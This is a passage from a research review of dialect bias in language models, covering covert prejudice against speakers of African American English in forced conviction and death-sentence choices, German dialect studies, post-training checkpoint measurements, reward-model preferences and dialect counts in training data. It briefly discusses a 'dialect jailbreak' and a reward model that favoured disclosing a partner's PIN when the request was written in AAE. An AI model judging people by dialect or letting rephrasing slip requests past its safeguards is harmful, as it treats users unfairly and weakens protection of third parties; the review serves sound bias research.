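The researchers next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. Those most strongly associated with AAE included cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian. Psychologist, professor and economist were most strongly associated with Standard English. On a 1-to-9 scale of prestige from an American survey, occupations scored on average about 0.8 points lower for each 0.1 increase in their association with AAE. The association accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5 alone, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant, partly because that model linked AAE so strongly with jobs in entertainment.

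For the criminal cases, the prompt presented one of the same tweets as a defendant's statement, followed by an unfinished sentence like *He should be*. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime. The researchers compared the probabilities of *convicted* and *acquitted*, after correcting for how likely each word was without a statement, and counted the more likely one as the verdict. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the choice was between *life* and *death*.

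| Model | Convictions, AAE | Convictions, standard | Death sentences, AAE | Death sentences, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

T5 showed no difference overall, and there were exceptions among the smaller models. The largest GPT-2 convicted equally often in both dialects, while the smaller RoBERTa and one of the T5 models chose death more often for speakers of Standard English. The models also could not decline to answer, whereas in practice a chatbot might well refuse to sentence someone to death based on a tweet. The experiments show the direction in which dialect shifts a forced choice, but the percentages don't predict what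 such a system would do in court.

### Larger models and human feedback

Larger models generally predicted AAE text better, but they did not show less covert prejudice. Stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest T5 to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa. In GPT-2 it stayed between 0.087 and 0.105, with no clear trend. Overt prejudice fell with size in T5 and RoBERTa. Learning to predict AAE well evidently does not remove a model's stereotypes about its speakers.

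To estimate the effect of human feedback (training in which people rate the model's answers), Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). When the prompt named race, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt used AAE text, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within the range of chance. The strength of the covert stereotypes did not change significantly either. Feedback therefore widened the gap between overt and covert prejudice by reducing overt prejudice. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and any other difference between them could have contributed.

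According to the researchers, developers know about open racism and filter and train against it, but had taken no measures against dialect prejudice. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it.

### Newer models

Models released since then still lean against dialect speakers. The contrast between overt and covert prejudice has proved less stable.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. They had each model rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, instead of reading off the probabilities of adjectives. They summarised the gap for each trait as Cohen's d, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If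 the standard version scores 0.3 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, d is 0.5, conventionally a medium effect.

When a model rated each tweet alone, nearly all gaps favoured Standard English, but most were small to moderate. For Llama, three-quarters of the traits had an effect size (d) below 0.5. The gap in determination was negligible in all three models and not statistically significant in Llama. The largest gaps were in articulation (0.59 to 0.69), incoherence and unsophistication. These are closer to judgments of style than of character, and someone who learned at school that Standard English is correct might give similar ratings without thinking that AAE speakers are lazy or aggressive.

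The gaps generally grew when a model rated the AAE and standard versions of a tweet side by side. DeepSeek's effect size (d) was above 0.5 for two-thirds of the traits when it rated tweets individually, and for every trait except determination when it compared the two versions. Its average effect increased by about half. Other versions of Llama showed gaps in the same direction, but their side-by-side effects were smaller than the main Llama model's. Fine-tuning Llama to give an AAE tweet the same scores as its standard version narrowed the gap for only about half of the traits and widened it for others.

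In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, on Wikipedia articles in seven varieties, such as Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated the 350 texts into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Each model then received a dialect text by Writer A and the standard version by Writer B, or the reverse, and had to assign each of ten adjectives to one of the writers.

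The bias score adds the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype to the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite, and subtracts 1. If the dialect writer gets four adjectives like *illiterate* and one like *scholarly*, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1, or 0.6. It would be 0 if dialect made no difference. For the trait "uneducated", GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0, the maximum. The results for "friendly" were mixed. Germans tend to regard dialect speakers as friendly, but most of the significant results linked them with unfriendliness, and several others were not significant.

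In a second task, the models wrote short profiles of the two writers and then made a recommendation, for example which writer should talk to a recruiter for psychiatrists and which should talk to one for farmworkers. GPT-5 Mini's score for "uneducated" was 0.91, which means about 95 of every 100 decisions followed the stereotype. In this task the models did associate dialect speakers with friendliness, as people do. As in the older study, larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

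Bui and colleagues also replaced the dialect text with a standard text that had about half of its words altered. For every trait except friendliness, dialect produced more bias than these errors did. This extends the check for typing errors to recent models, though in German. The very high scores show that the prejudice is consistent, but not that it is extreme, because a model reaches 1.0 by choosing the same writer every time, however slight its preference. The tests also always presented the two writers together, which produced more bias in Kondapally and colleagues' tests.

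Both studies found that naming the dialect often increased the bias. In most comparisons in the German decision task, the models were more biased when the prompt said that someone writes in dialect than when it contained dialect text. With AAE, the label increased the gaps for DeepSeek and the small GPT-4 model in side-by-side comparisons, but somewhat reduced them for DeepSeek and Llama when the models rated tweets one at a time. This does not quite contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who named a race rather than a dialect. Training that discourages insults about Black people may not stop a model from disparaging a way of speaking, even when the prompt names it.

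*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models linked AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative housing-related adjectives than they did Standard American English. In some contexts, however, the models favored Nigerian Standard English over Standard American English, even though speakers of Nigerian Standard English and Pidgin share a nationality and race. The low status of a variety may therefore also trigger prejudice, independently of who speaks it.

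### Dialect and stated identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond to users who state their identity and to users whose dialect suggests it. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in AAE (*Yo, I'ma need some help wif this*), Singlish or Standard English.

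The study measured how the models answered, not what they associated with the speakers. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come only from Gemma. Stating that the user was Black rather than white raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Gemma refused prompts in AAE far less often than prompts from a self-described Black user. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets a request past the model's safety training.

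Their own counts suggest a less dramatic conclusion, that Gemma became evasive mainly when users stated an identity. Of the 1,743 replies they classed as refusals, only 38 declined on policy grounds. Nearly all the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Standard English instructions with no stated identity drew 95 evasions. Instructions in AAE drew slightly more, 116, and those in Singlish drew only 16. There were 630 evasions when the user claimed to be Black, and the remaining 848 came when the user claimed to be white or Singaporean.

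The tone of the answers barely changed. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer was disrespectful, which was 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singlish than for white users. The invented dialect instructions are also close to caricature. The study offers little evidence that dialect speakers get hostile answers, but it does support one part of the earlier findings, that models react differently to a stated identity and to a dialect associated with it.

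Less accurate answers also put dialect speakers at a disadvantage, but they aren't necessarily a sign of prejudice, since a model may have misunderstood the question. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) found that models did better overall on a general knowledge test in Cairo's Arabic than in Sa'idi, Egypt's second most spoken dialect, though the gap varied by model.

### Portrayals in generated text

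GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 learned from web text collected before chatbots were common, so their prejudice cannot have come from chatbots' writing. Hofmann and colleagues suspect it came from the web, which includes mocking imitations of AAE, but they did not trace the stereotypes to particular documents. Training data written by a model could still pass the prejudice on, or add to it, if that model portrays dialect speakers negatively.

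The profiles in the German study come closest to measuring this. Bui and colleagues looked for words that appeared significantly more often in the profiles of one kind of writer than the other. In the task about education, most models used words such as *professor*, *researcher* and *Dr.* more for the standard writer. The words typical of the dialect writer's profile were mainly *linguist* and *dialect*. This difference in generated text follows the stereotype about education, although *linguist* is not a negative word. The models seem to have treated dialect as the most notable fact about the person.

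In these profiles, the model first read a dialect text and then described its writer. A generator that writes stories for a training set does the reverse, since it invents a character and then decides how that character talks. The two directions are related by Bayes' rule:

P(dialect | trait) = P(trait | dialect) × P(dialect) / P(trait)

Suppose that a generator writes stories with 100,000 characters, of whom 100 speak AAE, and that 10% of all the characters are criminals but 20% of the AAE speakers are. Then 20 of the AAE speakers are criminals, where an unprejudiced generator would have had 10. AAE speakers make up 0.2% of the criminals, twice their share of all characters. A student model trained on these stories would get very little AAE, and what it got would be skewed toward criminals.

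These numbers are invented, and a model's answers to two different prompts may not fit together so neatly. To measure the real figures, researchers could have a generator write many stories from prompts that don't mention dialect, then compare the jobs, morals and fates of the characters who speak it with those of the rest. Only counting stereotyped dialect speakers could be misleading, because a generator that never writes dialect would get a perfect score.

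### Labels that models assign

When models label or grade text for training, their prejudice could remove dialect from the training set, because a low rating can exclude a text. The ratings that Kondapally and colleagues collected are labels of this kind, and the largest gaps were for articulation and incoherence, which resemble qualities a developer might ask a grader to judge. A developer who kept only the texts that a model rated as articulate would probably discard more AAE than Standard English with the same content. This is an inference, because the researchers did not use the ratings to select training data. A grader with detailed instructions to judge only factual content might also behave differently.

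The side-by-side results suggest that a grader's prejudice would do the most damage in preference tuning when it compares a reply in AAE with one in Standard English. Such pairs should be rare, because models usually write both replies and seldom use AAE. The prejudice would matter more where the grader scores human writing, such as web pages, or where developers have deliberately collected some replies in dialect. Mire and colleagues (2025), whom Haq and Saldías cite, found that reward models, the automatic graders used in training, tend to score AAE lower.

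Fixing either the covert prejudice or the lack of dialect does not fix the other. An unprejudiced grader cannot add AAE that the generator never wrote, and a developer who instructs the generator to include AAE speakers might get more stereotypes along with more dialect.

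## At which training stage replies become standard

A chatbot's tendency to reply in Standard English could come from a base model that learned little dialect, from the example replies in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or from the labels in preference tuning. If the example replies are the cause, and other models wrote them, one model's default can pass to the next. Researchers can separate these possibilities by sending the same requests to checkpoints, the versions of a model that its developers saved after each stage.

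### Ten models at every stage

In October 2026, Kou and colleagues did this with ten open models whose developers had released a checkpoint for every post-training stage. Six are OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Three are Tülu models, which the same institute built on Meta's Llama models. The tenth is Zephyr, which a team at Hugging Face built on the base model Mistral 7B. The researchers could run the base models for OLMo and Zephyr.

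The 287 requests ask for things like advice, instructions, explanations and small talk. Each has versions in Standard American English, British English, Australian English, AAE, Appalachian English, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin. The British and Australian versions differ from the American one mainly in spelling. Each also has an informal and a formal version in Standard English, which show whether a model adapts to its user's style when dialect isn't involved. Rules, many based on eWAVE features, produced these versions, and nobody rated how natural the versions sound.

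To measure how far a model adapts, the researchers computed a convergence ratio from the dialect densities of requests and replies:

convergence ratio = (density in replies to dialect requests − density in replies to standard requests) / (density in dialect requests − density in standard requests)

Suppose the dialect requests have a density of 0.60 and the standard ones 0.10, while their replies have densities of 0.15 and 0.05. The ratio is 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.2, so the replies differ by a fifth as much as the requests do. For spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, the formula uses occurrences per 100 words instead of densities.

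The count again excludes phrases that a reply copies from the request, though this changes little. For OLMo-2-7B after all its preference tuning, the ratio for British spelling is 0.058 without copied phrases and 0.066 with them.

The ratio measures how much a model adapts its dialect to its user, not how much dialect it writes. A model that wrote AAE to everyone would score 0, and so would a model that never wrote it.

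The AAE figures also rest on only five features: *ain't*, *y'all*, multiple negation, *done* for completed actions, and *finna* or *gon*. The researchers left out the missing *-s* and the dropped *is* because their detectors gave false positives in up to 59% and 51% of replies to standard requests, respectively. In the request about the sister and the theater tickets, the measure therefore counts *y'all* but not *keep*. An AAE ratio near zero means that a few conspicuous features are missing, but the replies could still contain less conspicuous ones.

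### British spelling and informal style

The table gives the convergence ratios for six of the seven models with a released base. The last column of each group shows the checkpoint after direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Model | British spelling, base | after SFT | after DPO | Informal style, base | after SFT | after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.166 | 0.078 | 0.059 | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
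| OLMo-2-7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.131 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.062 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Zephyr | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.066 | 0.422 | 0.032 | 0.013 |

In OLMo-2-7B, SFT and DPO together cut the ratio for convergence to British spelling by about two-thirds from the base model. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, left the ratio almost unchanged at 0.060. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ratio fell from 0.150 to 0.075 at SFT and then stayed level. DPO lowered convergence to British spelling in nine of the ten models and to informal style in all ten.

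The drop at DPO is easier to interpret than the drop at SFT, because the checkpoints before and after DPO received requests in the same chat format. A base model has not learned that format, so for the main figures the researchers put each of its requests into a transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The measured effect of SFT depends heavily on this choice. OLMo-2-7B's base model had a ratio of 0.023 for informal style with the transcript and 0.413 with the chat format. After SFT the ratio was 0.039, slightly above the transcript figure and far below the chat-format figure.

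Kou and colleagues therefore tried a third format, in which the base model simply continues the user's text. They counted a drop at SFT only if it appeared with all three formats. Of the six models they tested this way, three showed such a drop for British spelling, and three of the six showed one for informal style.

The models still adjusted to a user's style after post-training. OLMo-2-7B, for example, answered formal requests more formally after DPO, with a ratio of 0.141. Post-training moved replies towards Standard English, and users who already wrote it lost nothing.

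Twelve other model families, including Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, have fewer checkpoints, so the researchers compared only the first and last checkpoint of each. Convergence to informal style fell in all twelve families. Convergence to British spelling fell in nine and was already low at the first checkpoint in the other three.

### AAE before and after SFT

The ratio for AAE was much lower to begin with. OLMo-2-7B's base model had a ratio of 0.001 with the transcript and only 0.022 when it continued the user's text, so it appears to have hardly written AAE even before post-training.

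But rules had converted those requests from Standard English. The researchers also ran a smaller test with 225 tweets by AAE speakers, each of which a person had translated into Standard English. In this test, the same base model had a ratio of 0.003 with the transcript, 0.080 when it continued the text and 0.150 with the chat format. The ratio was 0.008 after SFT and 0.009 after DPO.

OLMo-2-7B wrote AAE in some circumstances before SFT, but very little in any of them afterwards. The amount SFT removed depends on the format. Of the four models with a released base in this test, only OLMo-2-13B ended up writing less AAE than its base model in all three formats. The base model may also have been continuing the tweets rather than answering them.

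Granite-3.3-8B, from one of the twelve other families, is the clearest case of a base model that adapted to dialect. Its base version had ratios of 0.092 for AAE and 0.136 for Singlish, and its finished version had 0.001 and 0.003. No other base model in the main test exceeded 0.010 for AAE. Granite's developers released no intermediate checkpoints that the researchers could test, so the model could have lost this adaptation at any stage of post-training.

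### Five chatbots in October 2026

On 2 October 2026, the researchers sent 100 of the requests to five commercial chatbots, once in each version.

| Chatbot | Informal style | British spelling | AAE | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.053 | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.022 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.013 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
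| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.037 | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.012 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

None of the five models adapted noticeably to AAE, but all of them partly answered Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin. Kimi-K2.5's replies differed half as much as the requests did. Among the open models, the highest ratio for Pidgin after post-training was 0.046.

The study does not explain the exception. Pidgin replaces many of the most common English words with its own, such as *dey*, *don* and *na*, so a chatbot might treat it as a separate language and reply in it, as it would with French. AAE shares nearly all its words with Standard English, so it lacks that signal. Post-training can evidently leave some low-prestige varieties in place.

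### The matching bonus

Two models that both answer everyone in Standard English may still have learned different things about when to do so. To look beneath the replies, Kou and colleagues measured how each training stage changed the probability of two fixed replies to the same request. The standard reply comes from the SFT checkpoint. The matched reply has the same content, but rules have put it into the user's variety. For each reply, they computed the change per token:

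u(reply | request) = [log P(reply | request) after the stage − log P(reply | request) before it] / number of tokens

They then combined four of these changes into a matching bonus:

matching bonus = [u(matched | dialect request) − u(standard | dialect request)] − [u(matched | standard request) − u(standard | standard request)]

Suppose that after a request in AAE, DPO raises the matched reply by 0.02 and the standard reply by 0.05, a difference of −0.03. After the same request in Standard English, it raises them by 0.04 and 0.05, a difference of −0.01. The bonus is the first difference minus the second, or −0.02. DPO moves the model towards the standard reply for both users, but further for the AAE speaker.

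For OLMo-2-7B, the DPO bonus for AAE was −0.018 per token, or about −1.8 over a 100-token reply. This means the odds of the matched reply were about a sixth of what they would have been if DPO had treated the AAE speaker like a Standard English speaker. The bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten models, while the bonus for British and Australian spelling was not detectably negative in nine of the ten.

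The difference between the two groups arises partly because replies in AAE or Singlish start out less probable than replies with British spelling, and some DPO updates raise the probability of unlikely replies in general. The researchers therefore adjusted the bonuses for the probability and length of each matched reply. After this adjustment, British and Australian spelling received larger bonuses than AAE and Singlish in all ten models, by an average of 0.020 per token.

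Without the adjustment for probability and length, the result holds in nine models. The exception is OLMo-2-32B, which had a bonus of 0.017 for British spelling, 0.020 for AAE and 0.071 for Singlish. Its training did favour matching Singlish speakers most, and the order reverses only when replies of equal probability and length are compared.

SFT shows a similar contrast in the four models for which the researchers report it. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing.

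The bonus is a poor measure of how much dialect appears in generated text. If DPO made AAE replies much less likely, by the same amount for every user, the two brackets would cancel and the bonus would be zero. Developers mostly generate training data from Standard English prompts, so the second bracket alone would be a better measure.

### Failed predictions, and spelling against grammar

Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main runs and published every outcome, but they did not register the comparison that was positive in all ten models. The statistical model they did register gave a positive effect in nine of the ten language models, but a clearly positive one in only two. Its pooled estimate was 0.006, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.041. The statistical model had little power because there were only four varieties to compare, but the evidence for selective training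 is still weaker than the positive result in all ten models suggests.

They had also predicted that models would increasingly adapt to prestigious ways of writing but not to stigmatized dialects, and that this gap would grow mainly during DPO. The gap shrank in all ten models. In OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 0.230 in the base model to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO, because convergence to British spelling and informal style fell towards the level of convergence to AAE. They also predicted that convergence would rise with the number of dialect preference pairs added, but this prediction failed at every number they had registered.

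Even if the contrast in the matching bonus is real, prestige may not be the cause. The prestigious varieties differ from American English in spelling, such as *colour* for *color*, whereas AAE differs mostly in grammar, such as *ain't nobody*, which changes the structure of the sentence. The researchers' best answer is that Singlish particles such as *lah* also involve only single words, yet their effect had the opposite sign from that of British spelling in seven of the ten models. However, a particle adds a word to the sentence, unlike a respelling. Testing a prestigious grammatical feature, or a stigmatized spelling like *runnin*, would better distinguish the effect of prestige from that of the type of change.

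### How much dialect the preference data contained

Kou and colleagues used programs to search the prompts in two of the preference datasets for features of AAE and Singlish grammar. The programs flagged 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% of those for Tülu-3, compared with 0.03% of a collection of ordinary instructions written by people.

The true shares are probably even lower, because the detectors work badly on text from users. Experts checked 18 requests that the detectors had flagged in a collection of ChatGPT conversations and confirmed 3. The other 15 were mostly code, names and templates for creative writing.

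In the OLMo-2-7B data, the preferred and rejected replies to prompts flagged for AAE contained almost the same amount of AAE. The difference in density was −0.007, well within chance, and 87% of the pairs were ties, so a grader biased against AAE would have had almost no opportunity to penalize it. Any effect of DPO on dialect must therefore come mainly from what the labels reward in ordinary Standard English replies, perhaps a polished, explanatory style in which words like *ain't* are rare.

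### Zephyr

If models pick up Standard English from other models' writing, Zephyr should show it. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes training the model without any human annotation. The SFT data came from UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DPO, the team used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written replies rated by GPT-4. They took the highest-rated reply as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one.

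The audit by Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies retained 3% of AAE features, which is independent evidence that Zephyr's teacher avoided dialect. As expected, Zephyr's ratio for convergence to informal style fell from 0.422 in the base model, Mistral 7B, to 0.032 after SFT, the largest drop at that stage in any of the ten models. The ratio for Singlish fell from 0.021 to 0.004, and the ratio for Nigerian Pidgin fell from 0.024 to 0.007. The AAE ratio could not fall because it was already 0.000 in the base model.

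Student models readily pick up such habits from their teachers. When Tunstall and colleagues first trained on all of UltraChat, their model capitalized words wrongly, though only about 5% of the dataset had capitalization errors. It also opened answers to simple questions, such as how to clean a car, with remarks like "I don't have personal experiences". The team corrected the capitals with a program and filtered the dialogues down to about 200,000. A student that learns bad capitalization from 5% of its examples could certainly learn standard grammar when nearly all of them use it.

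Correcting and filtering the data may have made the examples more standard than what GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, so Zephyr does not show that dialect disappears without a filter. The base model also received its requests in a different format, and the OLMo-2-7B results show that format can greatly change the ratio for informal style.

The larger problem is that nobody trained a second Zephyr on replies written by people for comparison. Paid annotators who write model answers also tend to use Standard English, and a model trained on their answers might have changed just as much. Mistral AI's own chat version of a later Mistral 7B fell from 0.408 in the base model to 0.012, so such a drop does not depend on Zephyr's data. Zephyr shows that a model can become standard while learning from other models, but this does not establish that those models caused the change.

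### What reward models prefer

Researchers suspected early on that replies become standard during preference tuning. Kou and colleagues and the next study both cite *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that preference tuning affects English dialects unequally. That evidence did not show whether the graders themselves prefer Standard English.

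Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 of these graders, known as reward models, in *Rejected Dialects* (2025). They used rules to convert 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark into AAE, along with a preferred and a rejected reply to each. The rules changed the grammar and respelled words to show pronunciation.

All 17 reward models picked the preferred reply less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was *What is my partner's iPhone PIN?* but favoured a reply that gave the PIN when the prompt was *What my partner iPhone PIN?*

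All 17 models also scored the standard versions of replies higher than the AAE versions, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. They did so even when the prompt was in AAE, and on average their preference for standard replies was only slightly weaker than after a standard prompt.

The results for text by real AAE speakers are quite different. Mire and colleagues had the models score 2,365 human-written AAE texts, mostly tweets, and their standard translations. Six models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE texts significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The texts had no prompts, which may have made the scores less reliable, and tweets are not much like chatbot replies.

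The AAE produced by rules may be less reliable than the human-written AAE. A program that estimates how much a text resembles AAE gave the human-written texts an average score of 0.39. It gave the benchmark's preferred replies 0.06 before conversion and 0.10 after. The conversion therefore made the replies only slightly more like AAE, and it may have made them much less natural. Some of the reward models' apparent bias against AAE could be a response to text that the conversion damaged.

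Both studies examined Tülu-2-7B after DPO. It can serve as a reward model because comparing its probabilities with those from before DPO gives a score, much as in the matching bonus. Mire and colleagues found that it leaned towards standard replies slightly more after AAE prompts (0.45) than after standard ones (0.40). Kou and colleagues found that its matching bonus for AAE was negative (−0.011). This agreement modestly supports both findings, although each study used text converted by rules.

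*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) casts doubt on a general bias against AAE among reward models. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answers to reasoning problems, with the problems written in either AAE or Standard English. Scores were slightly higher with Standard English for algorithm problems and with AAE for logic and planning problems, and did not differ significantly for mathematics.

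The reward models also scored single word pieces as answers to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is. Pieces found only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher than pieces found only in the standard texts, such as *Calculate*. The test is odd, but it suggests that reward models don't penalize dialect words in every context. The reasoning problems varied only the dialect of the question, so they don't show how the models would have scored an answer in AAE.

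### Base models and AAE

Yang also tested nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. All nine had higher loss on the AAE versions of the reasoning problems than on the standard versions. Post-training cannot have caused this gap, because base models have not been through it. The gap averaged 0.56 per token on a natural-log scale, so the geometric mean probability per token was about 1.75 times as high for the standard text.

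Yang then computed the gradient for each text, the direction in which a training step on that text would change the model's weights. The gradients for the Standard English and AAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Two unrelated problems in Standard English had a higher similarity, 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a Standard English problem had almost the same effect as putting it into AAE, giving a similarity of 0.36.

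This does not mean that models learn less from AAE. Part of the difference could come from the model learning AAE itself, which it cannot learn from the standard version. The unrelated problems also came from the same benchmark and presumably share much of their phrasing and layout, which would raise their similarity. These measurements also do not show at which stage a model stops writing dialect. Yang trained no models and says that the experiments cannot identify when the disparities arise. The paper claims that the disparities accumulate at every step, but its evidence shows only differences at several separate points.

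### Weighing the three causes

A shortage of AAE in pretraining fits the high loss and OLMo-2-7B's weak response to converted AAE requests. It would explain a low starting point, but not why Granite stopped adapting to AAE or why OLMo-2-7B stopped answering real AAE tweets in AAE. It explains the shift away from British spelling even less, since that spelling is common on the web. Two of three model families can also still produce AAE features at more than half their usual rate when instructed to, so a lack of ability does not fully explain why they leave these features out by default.

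Example replies in Standard English are the best candidate explanation for the loss of AAE in post-training. In the test with real tweets, the base models of OLMo-2-1B, 7B and 13B adapted to AAE both with the chat format and when they continued the text, and most of that adaptation was gone after SFT. OLMo-3-7B fits less well, because its ratio with the chat format was only 0.013 before SFT and hardly changed afterward (0.012). The main reason for caution is that the format changed between the two checkpoints. SFT may have taught a model to reply as an assistant, in the Standard English of its examples, without making it any less likely to continue a tweet in AAE. Such a model would still be a poor source of dialect for the next model, because developers usually generate training data by asking an assistant to write it.

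The evidence for a general effect is strongest for preference labels, because all ten models converged less to informal style after DPO, with the format unchanged. SFT had already left almost no AAE for preference labels to remove. It remains uncertain whether graders would penalize AAE if they saw more of it, because the clearest results come from text converted to AAE by rules.

The order of the training stages also makes the causes hard to separate. DPO starts from the SFT model, and in OLMo-2 the replies that a grader compares come from models with similar training. A habit of replying in Standard English learned during SFT therefore limits which replies preference tuning can reward.

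## What audits of training data show

Comparisons between training stages point to the replies that models learn to imitate, but they don't show what those replies contain. When developers release their data, researchers can count the dialect forms in it. If they also know whether people or models wrote each dataset, they can check whether the models' text is more standard.

### American and British forms

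Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted forms of two standard varieties, American and British English. They compiled 1,813 matched pairs from reference works and word lists. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling, such as *color* and *colour*, and 275 are different words, such as *elevator* and *lift*. For each pair, they computed:

American share = American occurrences / (American occurrences + British occurrences)

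A dataset's overall share of American spellings depends on how auditors combine the spelling pairs. Suppose a dataset contains *color* 900 times and *colour* 100 times, but *liter* and *litre* only five times each. Adding up all occurrences gives 905 out of 1,010, or about 90% American. Averaging the shares of the two pairs gives (90% + 50%) / 2, or 70%. A few common words can dominate the total, while the average gives rare and common words equal weight.

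To cover grammar and phrasing too, Nayeem and Rafiei built a program called DiAlign. It splits a text into overlapping sequences of two to five words and looks up how often each one occurs in American and in British books. After discarding names and sequences made up only of very common words, it scores the rest:

score = log₂(American frequency / British frequency) × |American − British| / (American + British)

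The second factor gives less weight to sequences that are about equally common in both countries. Sequences that contain a word from the 1,813 pairs get 1.5 times the weight. Suppose one sequence is three times as common in American books, and another is four times as common in British ones. The first adds 1.58 × 0.5, or 0.79, to the American side, and the second adds 2 × 0.6, or 1.2, to the British side. The text is 0.79 / 1.99, or 40%, American, so DiAlign classifies it as British.

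DiAlign correctly classified 93% of 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's US news and half from the BBC's coverage of England. This test was probably easier than most of DiAlign's later uses, because news about England differs from American news in subject as well as dialect.

All six pretraining corpora favoured American English. The spelling and vocabulary columns average the shares across the pairs. The last column gives the percentage of documents that DiAlign classified as American in a sample of 10,000 from each corpus.

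| Corpus | Spelling | Vocabulary | Documents (DiAlign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (unpublished novels) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (mixed) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

BookCorpus dates from 2015 and C4 from 2020, before chatbots were common, so language models did not create American English's lead, though they could still be widening it.

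### Datasets written by people and by models

In the 11.6 million samples of the 21 post-training datasets, Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million occurrences of the paired forms, of which 76.17% were American. OpenOrca alone supplied 37% of the occurrences. The unweighted average of the American share across the 21 datasets is higher, at 79.5%.

Nayeem and Rafiei's figures for individual datasets allow a rough comparison of human-written and model-written data, though they did not make this comparison themselves. The American share in the table below is the total over all occurrences. The authorship column relies on general knowledge of how developers built these datasets, not on an inspection of their contents. A dataset counts as model-written if models wrote most of the replies, even when people wrote the requests.

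| Dataset | Who wrote most of the replies | American share |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM Evol-Instruct v2 | Models | 89.72% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Models | 86.86% |
| Alpaca Cleaned | Models | 85.35% |
| Nectar | Models | 85.09% |
| HelpSteer2 | Models | 84.72% |
| ShareGPT Vicuna | Models (ChatGPT) | 84.35% |
| UltraChat 200k | Models (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 84.23% |
| BeaverTails | Models | 83.48% |
| OpenAssistant v2 | People (volunteers) | 83.08% |
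| UltraFeedback Binarized | Models | 82.69% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Models | 81.81% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | Models, quoting web pages | 79.50% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Models | 78.87% |
| LIMA | People (mostly forums and how-to guides) | 78.78% |
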